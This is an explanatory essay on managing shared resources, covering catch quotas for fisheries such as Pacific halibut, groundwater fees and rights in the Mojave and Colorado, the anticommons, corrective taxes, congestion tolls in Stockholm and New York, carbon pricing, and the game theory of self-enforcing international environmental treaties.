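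The reply is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. Cox and colleagues studied only community-run systems, and of the principles they tested, nested organization had the weakest link with success. Higher layers can also do harm, as they did in Mawelle.

Southern California has examples of both success and failure at a scale between a village and a nation. Pumpers in three groundwater basins under Los Angeles negotiated limits on what they took, after falling water levels had threatened for years to let in seawater. In the larger Mojave area, Ostrom reports, a single agency tried to settle everyone's rights at once and dealt mainly with the biggest pumpers. People there could not agree on whether they shared one basin or several. The legal action stopped in 1974, and pumpers had still not limited what they took by the time of her book.

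## Do quotas and property rights stop overuse?

In 1996 a court approved an agreement that capped the Mojave pumpers' total pumping and gave nearly every user a share of the total, which the user could sell. Many fisheries now use a similar system, and emissions trading applies the idea to pollution. The cap limits total use and the shares divide that total among users, but a resource can have a cap without shares.

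A total catch limit protects the stock by capping how much fish boats may land in a year. Managers close the fishery once boats reach the limit. But the limit doesn't set each fisher's share, so each has a reason to catch the fish before others do.

Suppose an authority stops the eight token users once they have together put in 36 tokens, the joint optimum. Those tokens earn a rent of 324, and the users compete for it by buying faster boats. If each user's share of the tokens equals their share of the spending on speed, this is the contest described earlier, with a prize of 324. The eight users spend 283.5 in total and keep 40.5, compared with the 128 they would have kept with no limit. A limit can therefore save the fish and still make the fishers poorer, although the model leaves out what a healthier stock would earn them in later years.

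Individual quotas of 4.5 tokens also add up to 36, and they remove the reason to hurry, because nobody else can use up a user's tokens while he waits for good weather. The users then keep all 324.

Users with quotas still have a reason to cheat. If the others keep to their quotas, a user who goes slightly over gains at a rate of 7.875 per extra token. If inspectors detect one overrun in four, the fine must be more than 31.5 per extra token to deter him. Confiscating the illegal catch would not be enough, since a token brings in only about 14.

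Most modern schemes use catch shares, which are rights to a fixed fraction of the total allowed catch. The owner of a 1% share may land 500 tonnes if the limit is 50,000 tonnes, and 400 if it falls to 40,000. Supporters expect this to make owners look after the stock. A share should affect how owners think about the limit, because someone with 1% of the catch bears 1% of any cut and gets 1% of the later gains, and so weighs the two as a sole owner would. It does much less to deter illegal fishing, because an owner who lands an extra tonne keeps all of it and bears 1% of the damage.

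Owners can often sell or lease their shares, which moves the fishing to whoever can do it most cheaply. Suppose fish sell for $5 a kilo, and it costs one skipper $4 to catch a kilo and another $2. If the first sells his quota to the second for $2 a kilo, both are $1 a kilo better off.

### Pacific halibut

The halibut fishery off Alaska had science-based catch limits for most of the twentieth century. After the United States excluded foreign fleets in the 1970s, the stock recovered and more American boats joined in. Managers kept the catch down by shortening the season, from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 days in 1980 and two or three days by the late 1980s (Kotlarov 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). Some 3,500 boats took part, including open skiffs, because almost any boat was adequate. The season was not shrinking for lack of fish, since landings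 more than tripled between 1977 and 1988.

Crews had to fish on the open days whatever the weather. In British Columbia, where the season had shrunk from 60 days to six, one storm in about 1987 sank nine boats and killed three people, according to testimony to Canada's parliament on openparliament.ca. Alaskan crews also left gear behind in the rush, which kept killing an estimated 1.8 million pounds of halibut a year. Processors froze most of the catch because it all arrived at once.

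Canada switched to individual quotas first, and the higher prices its fishers then got did much to persuade Alaskan fishers to support them. Alaska's quotas began in 1995, when the season ran from 15 March to 15 November (Federal Register, 1995), and seasons have stayed at roughly eight months. Kotlarov reports that losses to abandoned gear fell by about 90% and that deaths at sea fell significantly over the next six years. The fleet had been exceeding its catch limit by as much as 7.6% in some areas, but has since caught an average of 6% less than its limit.

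The commercial halibut fishery off Washington, Oregon and California kept a catch limit without individual quotas, and boats continued to race for fish. They were still fishing in ten-hour openings more than two decades after Alaska's boats had stopped doing so. SeafoodNews' *PFMC OKs a 3-day Halibut Season* reports that regional managers approved a change to three-day openings for 2020.

Quotas have not kept halibut plentiful. The International Pacific Halibut Commission (IPHC), which sets the limits for both countries, estimates in *A Compendium of Published Meeting Documents* (2026) that the stock fell by 34% from 2016 to 2024 and has since risen by 8%. The total limit for 2026 is 29.33 million pounds, the lowest in the commission's history, according to National Fisherman's *Halibut quota hits record low as fishermen compete for shrinking catch* (2026). Managers mostly blame a shortage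 of young fish and low weights. The average 20-year-old female measured 168 centimetres in 1985 and 123 in 2014, for reasons that are not fully understood. Individual quotas can't fix these problems, but they make it easier to enforce a lower limit when the stock declines.

### Do catch shares prevent collapse?

Halibut may be the standard example partly because the change went so well. In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) matched 39 U.S. catch-share fisheries with similar fisheries that had no catch shares and compared how the catch was spread over the year. On average, catch shares slowed the race. *Slowing the race to fish*, their own account of the work, describes a few surprising cases in which the season became more compressed. These tended to involve cheaper fish where boats catch several species, perhaps because fishers caught the cheaper ones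 quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

Besides slowing the race to fish, tradable quotas are associated with fewer collapsed fisheries. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello et al., 2008) examined records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had tradable quotas by the end. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was below 10% of its highest catch up to then. By 2003 about 27% of all fisheries had collapsed, and the rate among those with quotas was roughly half the rate among the rest. Catch is a crude measure of collapse because a strict limit can look like a collapse, but that error would make quotas seem less effective than they are.

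A more serious problem is that governments may have given quotas to fisheries that would have done well anyway. Costello et al. accepted that this could create a fixed gap between the two groups, so they tested whether the gap grew with each year under quotas, and matched fisheries by ecosystem, genus or species. Each extra year lowered the chance of collapse by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, about enough to cancel the upward trend in other fisheries. They calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9% would have been in collapse by 2003. That is a large extrapolation from 121 fisheries, many in Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia.

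Isaksen and Richter (2018), in *Tragedy, property rights, and the commons*, tried harder to isolate the effect of quotas. Their main data covered 7,234 combinations of a species and a national fishing zone from 1961 to 2006, about 4% of which got quotas. As feared, fisheries that later got quotas were already on a better path than others before the quotas began. After Isaksen and Richter allowed for national income, the condition of other stocks in the same waters and many other factors, quotas still lowered the probability of collapse by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. The benefit was small for the first 10 to 15 years, but reached 11 points after 20 years and 21 after 26.

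They also looked for something that would make fishing quotas more likely without directly affecting the fish, and chose the number of tradable permit schemes that neighbouring countries had five years earlier for other things, such as water, forests and pollution. This method gave a larger reduction, of 13 to 15 points, with two sets of controls. The estimate with no controls was too imprecise to mean much, and the one with the fullest set showed an increase that was not statistically significant. When they counted only new collapses, all four versions showed a reduction.

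As a further check, they treated other fish in the same countries' waters as if they had been put under quotas. If these countries were simply getting better at managing fish, those stocks should have improved too. They didn't, and some did slightly worse, possibly because boats had switched to catching them.

The evidence that quotas help prevent collapse is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is weaker when researchers measure fish in the water instead of fish landed. Only about 2% of the observations had such data, and in that sample the effect was favourable but not statistically significant. Several earlier studies found that catch shares made catches steadier without clearly increasing the stock. One explanation, from a 2018 study by Christopher Costello and Corbett Grainger, is that quotas help overexploited stocks and make no difference to healthy ones.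 If so, an average over both would hide much of the benefit to overexploited stocks.

Quotas that succeed in rich countries may not work elsewhere. Almost all the quota fisheries were in countries with strong legal systems, and Isaksen and Richter found the largest effects where the rule of law was strongest. A government gains little by announcing a quota it can't enforce. Quotas also worked better for fast-growing species, many of which live in the tropics, where legal institutions are often weaker.

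The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) classes 37.6% of the fish stocks it assesses as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). The figure was 37.7% in the FAO's 2024 report and 35.5% in its 2025 review, but the FAO changed its methods between the two, so these small changes are weak evidence of a trend. Larger stocks tend to be in better condition, and 72.6% of the assessed catch comes from stocks that the FAO considers sustainably fished.

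The differences between regions are much larger. In the Northeast Pacific, 89.3% of stocks are sustainably fished, compared with 45.7% in the Mediterranean and Black Sea, according to Fish Focus' *MSC responds to the FAO's State of World Fisheries and Aquaculture 2026* (2026). FAO official Manuel Barange told Mongabay that insufficient management is a bigger problem than illegal fishing. But management includes much more than catch shares, so the regional gap can't show how much catch shares contribute.

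### The limit or the trading?

Catch shares always come with a total limit, so some of their apparent benefit may come from the limit. Comparing tradable quotas with quotas that owners can't sell is one check, since both have a limit. Isaksen and Richter estimated that tradable quotas lowered the probability of collapse by 7 to 9 percentage points and non-tradable ones by 4 to 6, but the difference was mostly not statistically significant. In Chile, which had both kinds, the figures were 11 and 6.6 points, but they came from only 25 fisheries. Trading may help to protect fish, but individual quotas seem to protect them without it. The clearest argument for trading is that it lowers the cost of fishing.

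Groundwater in the Mojave, the driest desert in North America, provides a rare measure of what quotas and property rights are worth together. The water table fell by 30 feet between 1964 and 1990 as farmers grew alfalfa and pistachios. A court settlement then gave each user a share based on how much they had pumped from 1986 to 1990, and reduced the total over time. The scheme's boundary followed the edge of an existing water agency and a feature of the landscape, so it left out part of the aquifer.

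*Do Environmental Markets Improve on Open Access?* (Ayres, Meng and Plantinga, 2019) compared farmland just inside that boundary with farmland just outside it. Both sides sit above much the same water, but land inside was worth 220% more. In the late 1970s the gap had been about a third as large and not statistically significant. That earlier gap may have reflected an expectation that the scheme would come, since there had already been failed attempts to create one.

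Ayres and colleagues treat their estimate as a minimum because a higher water table benefits land on both sides of the boundary, and comparing the two sides misses that shared benefit. They put the total gain to farms and cities at $422 million to $481 million, while the scheme cost $40 million to set up. These totals assume that land far from the boundary resembles land near it in ways they could not observe. By their rough calculation, trading accounts for at most 39% of the net benefit. The rest presumably came from limiting pumping and making each user's claim secure.

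Anyone with land above the part of the aquifer outside the scheme could still pump from it, and well drilling there jumped when the restrictions inside took effect. Ayres and colleagues see this as a sign that the restrictions had left more water in the ground. The token game also predicts this increase when only some users hold back. If a cap covers only part of a resource, users outside it take some of what it saves.

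### Who ends up with the quota?

When Alaska introduced halibut quotas, about 5,000 people received free shares in proportion to their past catches. They had to have owned or leased a boat that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990, so deckhands and hired skippers got nothing. Some owners had expected shares to be based on past catches and kept fishing at a loss to build up a record that would earn them quota.

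Each share was worth roughly the profit from all the future catches it allowed. Anyone who joins later has to buy shares, which is hard for young fishers with little collateral for a loan. Small remote villages also lost quota as residents sold theirs or moved away. Since 2004 regulators have let certain villages buy shares for their residents to use, but by about 2017 only four of the 46 eligible communities had done so.

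Economists reply that some concentration is the purpose of the scheme. A fishery where 3,500 boats once landed the whole catch in two days doesn't need that many boats, and people who sell their shares leave with money they wouldn't otherwise have. This is a fair answer for the sellers, but it doesn't help a deckhand who never had a share to sell or a village whose fish plant closes.

Alaska tried to prevent the worst of this by capping how much quota any one person could hold, reserving some of it for small boats, and requiring most owners to be on board when their fish were caught. The last rule had exceptions, which many owners used. In 2016 hired skippers landed over 37% of the halibut caught under the quotas for boats that deliver their fish to processors. Some ageing owners reportedly took 65% to 75% of the profit while the crew did the work.

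Much of the unfairness comes from giving the shares away, which is a separate decision from making them tradable. Auctioning them would have given the windfall to the public, but American law prohibited that at the time. Ayres and colleagues did not study how the gains in the Mojave were divided, according to UC Santa Barbara's *A System for Success*.

### Too many owners

Property rights can also cause underuse. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), the American legal scholar Michael Heller asked why many Moscow shops stood empty in the early 1990s while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. He found that different bodies held the rights to sell, lease, occupy and collect income from the same shop, and a trader needed all of them to agree. Heller called this an anticommons, a resource that is underused because several owners can each stop others from using it.

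The economists James Buchanan and Yong Yoon showed in 2000 that the anticommons, where several owners can each charge for access to a resource, leads to underuse, the mirror image of overuse in the commons. Suppose the token resource has eight owners, and each can charge a toll on every token that outsiders put in. Outsiders keep adding tokens as long as each one earns more than the tolls plus the 5 it would earn elsewhere. A sole owner would charge 9, which brings in 36 tokens and the full rent of 324. Eight owners each charge 2, so the tolls add up to 16 and only 8 tokens come in.

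| | Tokens in the resource | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| **One owner** | 36 | 324 |
| **Eight users, each free to add tokens** | 64 | 128 |
| **Eight owners, each charging a toll** | 8 | 128 |

The two groups of eight lose the same amount for the same reason. An owner who raises his toll ignores the income that the other owners lose when outsiders stay away, just as a user ignores the harm to other users. The anticommons may do less lasting damage, because unused fish can go on breeding, though an empty shop earns nothing for anyone.

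This problem arises when people have to combine their rights. Catch shares avoid it because owners can fish their quotas without asking one another. The American oil companies that raced to drain a shared field faced both tragedies, since any of them could also refuse to join a shared plan. State laws that bind a reluctant minority deal with such holdouts but override some owners' wishes.

A seemingly severe anticommons may cause little trouble in practice. Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg warned in 1998 that patents on genes and research tools could block medical research, because a scientist might need permission from dozens of owners. When John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers in 2005, only about 1% reported that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. Few regularly checked for patents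 on what they were using.

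## Do taxes and charges reduce overuse?

A charge makes each unit of use cost more but lets users decide how much to take, whereas a quota limits the amount each user may take. If the charge equals the harm that one more unit of use does to others, economists call it a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed the idea in 1920.

### The right charge

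Without a tax, a user in the static model adds effort until A − bX = bx. A tax of t per unit moves his stopping point to A − t − bX = bx. At the joint optimum, total effort is A/(2b), and the other users supply (n − 1)/n of it. One more unit takes b from each of their units, so the tax should be

t = A(n − 1)/(2n)

For the eight token users, the tax is 18 × 7/16, or 7.875 per token, which equals the other seven's combined loss when one user adds a token at the optimum. With the tax, a user's best choice is to put in half the difference between 40.5 and the number of tokens the others put in. If they put in 31.5, his best choice is 4.5, which is his share of the optimum.

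A regulator who sets a tax equal to the harm an extra token does now will set it too high. With 64 tokens in the resource, an extra one costs the other seven users a combined 14. A tax of 14 per token would cut the total to about 14 tokens, far below the optimum of 36. The right tax is lower because an extra token does less harm when the other users have fewer tokens in the resource.

### Who gets the money?

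The tax raises the rent from 128 to 324, but the users pay most of it to the government.

| | Tokens in the resource | Rent | Tax paid | Users keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No tax** | 64 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| **Tax, revenue spent elsewhere** | 36 | 324 | 283.5 | 40.5 |
| **Tax, revenue returned** | 36 | 324 | 283.5 | 324 |

In this model, any group of two or more users loses from the tax if none of the revenue is returned to them. Together they keep 1/n of the possible rent with the tax and 4n/(n + 1)² without it. A hundred users lose little, dropping from 4% to 1% of the possible rent, because competition had already destroyed nearly all of it. The eight users lose more, but returning 87.5 of the 283.5 in revenue, a little under a third, would leave them as well off as before.

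The government can't return the money in proportion to use, because that would cancel the tax. Equal shares work better, but a user who puts in an extra token gets back an eighth of the tax on it, so the tax has to rise to 9 to have the same effect. Each user then pays 40.5, gets 40.5 back and keeps all his rent.

Free quotas also leave the whole 324 with the users, who don't have to trust the government to return it. Smith and Andersson report in *Conserving groundwater* that farmers who expect limits on pumping usually prefer quotas or subsidies to fees.

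### Prices or quantities?

If the regulator knows everything, a tax of 7.875 and a limit of 36 tokens produce the same use. In 1974, the American economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a tax or a limit is better when the regulator is unsure how much users gain. Suppose A could be 14 or 22 instead of 18, perhaps because the price of fish changes. The users know which it is, but the regulator has to choose the tax or the limit beforehand.

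| | Best total | Total with a limit of 36 | Total with a tax of 7.875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A is 14** | 28 | 36 (loses 16 of rent) | 21.8 (loses 9.7) |
| **A is 22** | 44 | 36 (loses 16 of rent) | 50.2 (loses 9.7) |

Use doesn't adjust at all under the limit, but it adjusts too much under the tax because the tax stays the same even though the harm from each token changes with total use. In this example the tax does better.

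Whether a tax or a limit works better depends on how fast the harm and the gain from one more token change as total use rises. Here, each token added to the total raises the harm that the next one does to others by about 0.22 and lowers the user's own gain from it by about 0.28. The tax therefore misses the best total by 0.22/0.28, or about 0.79, times as much as the limit does. In general, a tax is better if the harm rises more slowly than the gain falls, and a limit is better if the harm rises faster. This is Weitzman's rule for the case where both rates are constant and only the users' gains are uncertain.

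A tax tends to work better than a limit for carbon dioxide, which builds up in the atmosphere over centuries, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm from the next tonne. A limit tends to work better for a fish stock close to collapse, because a slightly larger catch could destroy it. Governments can combine the two, for example by issuing a limited number of permits and selling extra ones at a high fixed price.

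### Roads

A driver who joins a busy road slows everyone behind him but counts only his own delay. In a trial in the first half of 2006, Stockholm charged drivers up to 20 kronor, then under $3, each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across that boundary fell by about a fifth. Most of the lost traffic came back when the trial ended in July, and traffic fell again after the city made the charge permanent in 2007. This is stronger evidence than most policies have, because any other cause would have had to change at the same three times.

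In January 2025, New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street at busy times and a quarter of that overnight. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the toll and spends the proceeds on public transport, reported 27 million fewer vehicles in the first year, 11% below an estimate of normal traffic. According to slides from the Transportation Research Board, that estimate came from counts in October 2023, adjusted for the season.

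Driving inside the zone fell by less than entries did. The MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026) found that vehicles drove 7.1% fewer miles there between January and September 2025, and that speeds in and around the zone rose by 4.6% through October. Taxis help explain the gap, because they can pay a smaller per-trip charge, which they pass on to the passenger, and they made slightly more trips than before. A true corrective tax would also charge more for driving around all day than for driving one block.

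Traffic has continued to fall under the toll. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of the MTA's camera counts, found that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% below the same period of 2025. Cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while taxis and other hired cars rose by 2%. The toll may not have caused this further fall, since the MTA's *Bridges & Tunnels Committee Meeting* (2026) notes that petrol prices rose by nearly 19%.

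The toll's effect on traffic speed is less clear. SparkyData reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds fell to 6.5 miles an hour, the lowest in its open records. A working paper based on Google Maps data estimated that traffic in the zone was about 11% faster than it would have been without the toll. Both can be right if speeds were already falling and the toll made them fall less. A city health department report found that the toll had only minor effects on air pollution, according to *Congestion pricing hasn’t changed much about NYC’s air quality, city report finds* (Warren, 2026).

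The MTA's *CBDTP Financial Report* shows that drivers paid about $700 million in tolls in 2025. After costs, the toll raised over $550 million in its first year and another $257 million in the first five months of 2026.

The Trump administration tried to cancel federal approval of New York's toll in February 2025. Judge Lewis Liman ruled against it in March 2026, and the government appealed in June (Colon, 2026, *Feds Characterize Trump As Mercurial King*). On 30 November the appeal was still before the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the toll remained in force. Meyer and Colon (2026), in *MTA Lawyer To Judge*, count nine other federal and state lawsuits or rulings in the MTA's favour. In November, the administration announced $100 million in grants that cities could use for traffic schemes, including tolls like New York's (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end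 NYC*).

### Groundwater

Farmers in Colorado's San Luis Valley chose to tax themselves. They pumped heavily during a drought in 2002, and over the next three years the aquifer lost 740,000 acre-feet of water. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The pumping also drained streams that other farmers had older rights to, so the state threatened to shut wells down.

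The valley's farmers helped defeat a proposed state fee of $40 per acre-foot in the 1990s, but in 2011 those in its largest water district began paying a fee of their own. It started at $45 per acre-foot and reached $150 in 2017, although pumping an acre-foot had previously cost at most $55. Smith and Andersson attribute the farmers' acceptance of this fee partly to how the money was used. The state's fee would have paid for projects elsewhere, while the farmers' own fee compensated holders of older water rights and paid some farmers to leave land unplanted.

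*Responding to a Groundwater Crisis* (Smith, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) compared these farmers with others in the valley who did not yet pay a fee. Average pumping fell by 24 acre-feet per farm inside the district but rose by 55 acre-feet outside it, where farmers pumped more because of the same dry weather. The fee therefore appears to have reduced pumping by 79 acre-feet per farm, about 30% of the earlier amount. A fuller statistical analysis in the paper put the reduction at 33%. The researchers had only two years of earlier records to check that the two groups had been following the same trend.

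Farmers mostly saved water where doing so cost them least. They planted less alfalfa, which needs a lot of water, watered many other crops less and left more land fallow. Potatoes, the valley's most valuable crop per acre, got as much water as before on slightly smaller fields. A uniform quota would have forced potato growers to cut as much as everyone else unless they could buy extra water.

The Payne Institute's *Economic Incentives and Conservation* (2018) reports that the fee strengthened norms in favour of saving water, so it doesn't seem to have weakened people's own sense of duty the way the outside rule apparently did among the Colombian villagers. Perhaps it mattered that the farmers had imposed the fee on themselves.

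Even so, the aquifer held 1.21 million acre-feet less in 2023 than in 2000, though Smith and Andersson estimate that the loss would have been about twice as large without the fee and the payments for leaving land unplanted. Raising the fee to $150 did not increase the percentage saved. In *Irrigators’ Perspectives on Water Management and Adaptation in the San Luis Valley*, Lauer, Smith and colleagues (2024) say the valley's total groundwater use must still fall by about a third over the next decade.

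In 2024 the farmers decided to raise the fee to $500, but court challenges have delayed the increase. Each farmer lets some stream water sink into the aquifer and pays the fee only on pumping beyond that amount. A farmer who pumps less can sell the difference. At $500, few would want to pump more than they had put back plus what they could buy from neighbours. The fee would then work almost like a cap with tradable quotas, except that a desperate farmer could still exceed the cap by paying the fee.

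### Carbon

Governments put a price on carbon dioxide by taxing it or through emissions trading, in which they limit total emissions and firms buy and sell permits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) pooled 483 estimates from 80 studies of 21 such schemes. Each estimate compares actual emissions with what they would probably have been without the scheme. On average, introducing a carbon price cut emissions by 10.4%.

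That average is probably too high, because journals prefer statistically significant results, and a small, noisy study tends to get one only when it happens to overestimate the effect. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues corrected for this by keeping only the estimates precise enough to detect a real effect reliably, about 30% of the total. The average fell to 6.8%. They also judged that 46% of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, for instance because of a poor comparison group, but excluding those studies hardly changed the original average.

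| Scheme | Average price per tonne in the studies | Cut in emissions, before correction |
|---|---|---|
| **EU emissions trading** | $20 | 7.3% |
| **British Columbia's carbon tax** | $18 | 5.4% |
| **China's regional trading pilots** | $3 to $8 | 13.1% |

The Chinese pilots had the lowest prices and the largest effect, and across all the schemes, differences in price did not explain differences in effect. Price may still matter, because China may have had more cheap ways to cut emissions. Tracking emissions as the price changes within one scheme would be a better test, but Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found only nine studies that estimated how emissions respond to the price. They also found no consistent difference between the effects of taxes and trading.

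The EU figure comes mostly from years when permits were cheap. They cost less than €10 for much of the 2010s but more than €80 for much of 2022 and 2023, after the EU reduced the supply. By 2024, according to the European Commission, emissions from the power stations and factories in the scheme were about 50% below their 2005 level, but subsidies for wind and solar power and changes in fuel prices caused part of that fall.

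Jonathan Colmer and colleagues (2024) compared French manufacturers in the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar firms outside it. They found that the scheme had cut emissions by 14% to 16% with no detectable loss of output or jobs. They also found no sign that the firms had moved their polluting production elsewhere.

### Low charges and repeals

Most carbon prices are far below the harm they are supposed to reflect. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put that harm at about $190 per tonne, nearly ten times the average EU price in the table. Estimates of the harm vary widely, but the main obstacle to higher prices is political. People notice a charge as soon as they fill the tank, while the benefit of lower emissions is spread across the world and over several generations. A country that charges for emissions when others don't may also lose business to them. Border charges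 are meant to prevent this.

Australia began charging large emitters A$23 per tonne in July 2012. Prime Minister Julia Gillard had said before the previous election that there would be no carbon tax, and the opposition leader, Tony Abbott, made repeal the centre of his campaign. He won in 2013, and parliament abolished the charge in July 2014. The government had compensated most households through tax cuts and higher benefits, but people received these separately from the electricity bills that showed the cost. Two years was also too short to produce good evidence, and Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found only studies with a high risk of bias.

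France's fuel taxes already included a carbon charge of €44.60 per tonne, which the government planned to raise to €55 in 2019 and to more than €86 by 2022. In November 2018, protesters in yellow vests, many from places where people have to drive, began blocking roads across the country. The government, which had offered households little of the revenue, cancelled the increase within weeks.

In theory a rebate should fix this, as it does for the eight users. Soon after the protests, Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre surveyed French people about a higher carbon tax, with the proceeds shared equally among all adults. They estimated that about 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents expected to, and most rejected the plan. Opponents tended to disbelieve information that they would gain.

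Matto Mildenberger and colleagues (2022) found that carbon tax rebates had done little to raise public support in Canada and Switzerland. Canada returned about 90% of the revenue from its fuel charge to households, most of which got back more than they paid directly. But they also found that many Canadians underestimated what they received, and that telling them the true amount didn't raise support. Canada stopped charging consumers in April 2025, though it kept a carbon price for industry, and British Columbia dropped its consumer carbon tax on the same day.

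In Stockholm, experience of the charge changed more minds. Most residents opposed the toll before the trial, a narrow majority voted to keep it afterwards, and about 70% supported it within about five years. When other people drove less, drivers there could notice the benefit on their next trip. The farmers in Colorado also stood to benefit directly when their neighbours pumped less, since neighbours pumping within a quarter of a mile caused about half of the drop in the water level at a typical well. A motorist who pays a carbon tax doesn't get such an immediate benefit in return.

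## When do agreements between states hold?

A government can enforce a carbon tax on its motorists, but no higher authority can make it adopt the tax in the first place. States choose which courts may judge them, and they can usually leave a treaty by giving notice. A treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that joining and keeping it is in each party's own interest.

A state can free ride on a treaty in two ways, as Finus (2008) explains in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*. It can stay out and still benefit from what the members do, or it can join and break its promises. The simplest models deal only with the first, since they assume that members keep their promises. In these models, a treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

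### Why large treaties fall apart

Suppose ten identical countries can cut their emissions. Each unit cut anywhere is worth 1 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because cutting further would cost it more than it gains. If all ten do this, each nets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If they instead maximized their combined net benefit, each would cut 10 units and net 100 − 50 = 50.

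Suppose k countries sign a treaty and choose the cuts that are best for them as a group. Each unit cut is worth k to the members combined, so each member cuts k units, while each outsider still cuts one.

| Members | Total cut | Each member nets | Each outsider nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| **3** | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| **4** | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| **9** | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| **10** | 100 | 50 | none |

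A country that leaves a treaty of k members cuts one unit instead of k, which saves it (k² − 1)/2. The other k − 1 members each cut one unit less, because there is one country fewer to benefit from their cuts. The total cut therefore falls by 2(k − 1), and the country that left loses that much. Leaving pays if

(k² − 1)/2 > 2(k − 1)

Dividing both sides by k − 1 reduces this to k > 3. A country gains nothing by leaving a treaty with three members, but it does gain by leaving one with four or more. The number of countries that share the problem doesn't appear in the condition, so the limit is three members whether there are ten countries or 200. Among ten countries, a three-member treaty captures 12% of the possible gain from cooperating. Among 100, it captures about 0.1%.

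In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. The number of countries a stable treaty can include depends on how the costs and benefits of cutting emissions change as cuts deepen. If damage grows faster than emissions do, the limit is two, because outsiders respond to the members' cuts by cutting less themselves. If the cost of cutting each further unit of emissions levels off at deep cuts, as it might once a new technology is in place, larger treaties can be stable.

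### Threats that hurt the countries that make them

Repeated dealings do less to sustain cooperation among states than among herders. Patient herders can threaten to go back to overgrazing if anyone cheats, but states can always meet again and agree to forgive the cheater. A threat between states is therefore believable only if the countries that must carry it out would not be better off forgiving.

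Suppose each of n countries decides every year whether to cut emissions, at a cost of 1, and each country's cut is worth b to every country. If all of them cut, each nets nb − 1. After one has cheated, the others can stop cutting for a year while the cheat makes amends by cutting alone, and each of them then nets b. They will go through with this only if b is at least nb − 1, which means

n ≤ 1 + 1/b

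If b is 0.5, at most three countries can sustain full cooperation. If b is 0.005, as many as 201 can, but each gains only 0.005 a year. With 100 countries and a b of 0.5, each would gain 49 from full cooperation, so much that nobody would believe a threat to stop cooperating. Barrett (1998) likewise concludes in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that cooperation can fail among three countries on some problems and hold among 200 on others. In his model, all the world's states can cooperate only when they gain little from it.

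### Keeping more countries in

A treaty can include a minimum-participation rule, under which it takes effect only if enough countries join. If all ten countries have to join, each one chooses between netting 50 with the treaty and 9.5 without it, so all of them should sign. But if one country refuses, the other nine can go ahead anyway and net 41.5 each instead of 9.5, while the one that refused nets 81.5. A pact among the eight token users has the same weakness.

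Side payments can attract an outsider to a treaty, but they don't keep the paying countries in it. A fourth country that joins a treaty of three loses 1.5, while the three existing members gain 2.5 each. The members could cover the newcomer's loss by paying 0.5 each and still be better off. But each would then net 13.5, and could get 15.5 by quitting if the newcomer stayed. Payments are more useful where countries differ, since a rich country that gains a lot from cuts can pay for cheap cuts in a poor country that would otherwise gain little.

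Penalties on outsiders work better in this model. Suppose every member puts up trade barriers that cost each outsider an amount p. A country that leaves a treaty of k members then faces k − 1 such penalties, and the largest stable treaty has

3 + 2p

members. A penalty of 1 from each member supports a treaty of five countries, and a penalty of 3.5 supports all ten. The formula assumes that the barriers cost the members nothing. A complete ban on trade would hurt their own consumers and exporters too, but a small tariff brings in revenue and may even leave a large importer better off. That makes it a more believable threat than a promise to pollute.

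### Climate clubs and border charges

The American economist William Nordhaus turned this idea into a proposal in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015). Club members would agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide, which each could impose through a tax or emissions trading. They would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, regardless of how much carbon dioxide was emitted in making the goods. In Nordhaus's simulations, the only groups of countries that were stable without penalties made minimal emissions cuts. Small trade penalties were enough to support a large club that made deep cuts.

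Small tariffs can have this effect because trade is large relative to the cost of moderate cuts. If a country sells a fifth of its output to the club and its exporters absorb a 3% tariff, it loses 0.6% of its output, which may be more than a modest carbon price would cost it. A higher carbon price needs a higher tariff. The proposal also depends on outsiders not responding with their own tariffs, and Nordhaus suggested changing trade law to forbid such retaliation. A club that began without the United States or China would have trouble enforcing that rule against them.

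The European Union's carbon border charge is much narrower, covering a few products, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertilisers. Importers pay roughly what an EU producer would have paid for the emissions. EU law applies the charge to goods that arrive from January 2026 and phases it in until 2034, as EU producers lose their free permits.

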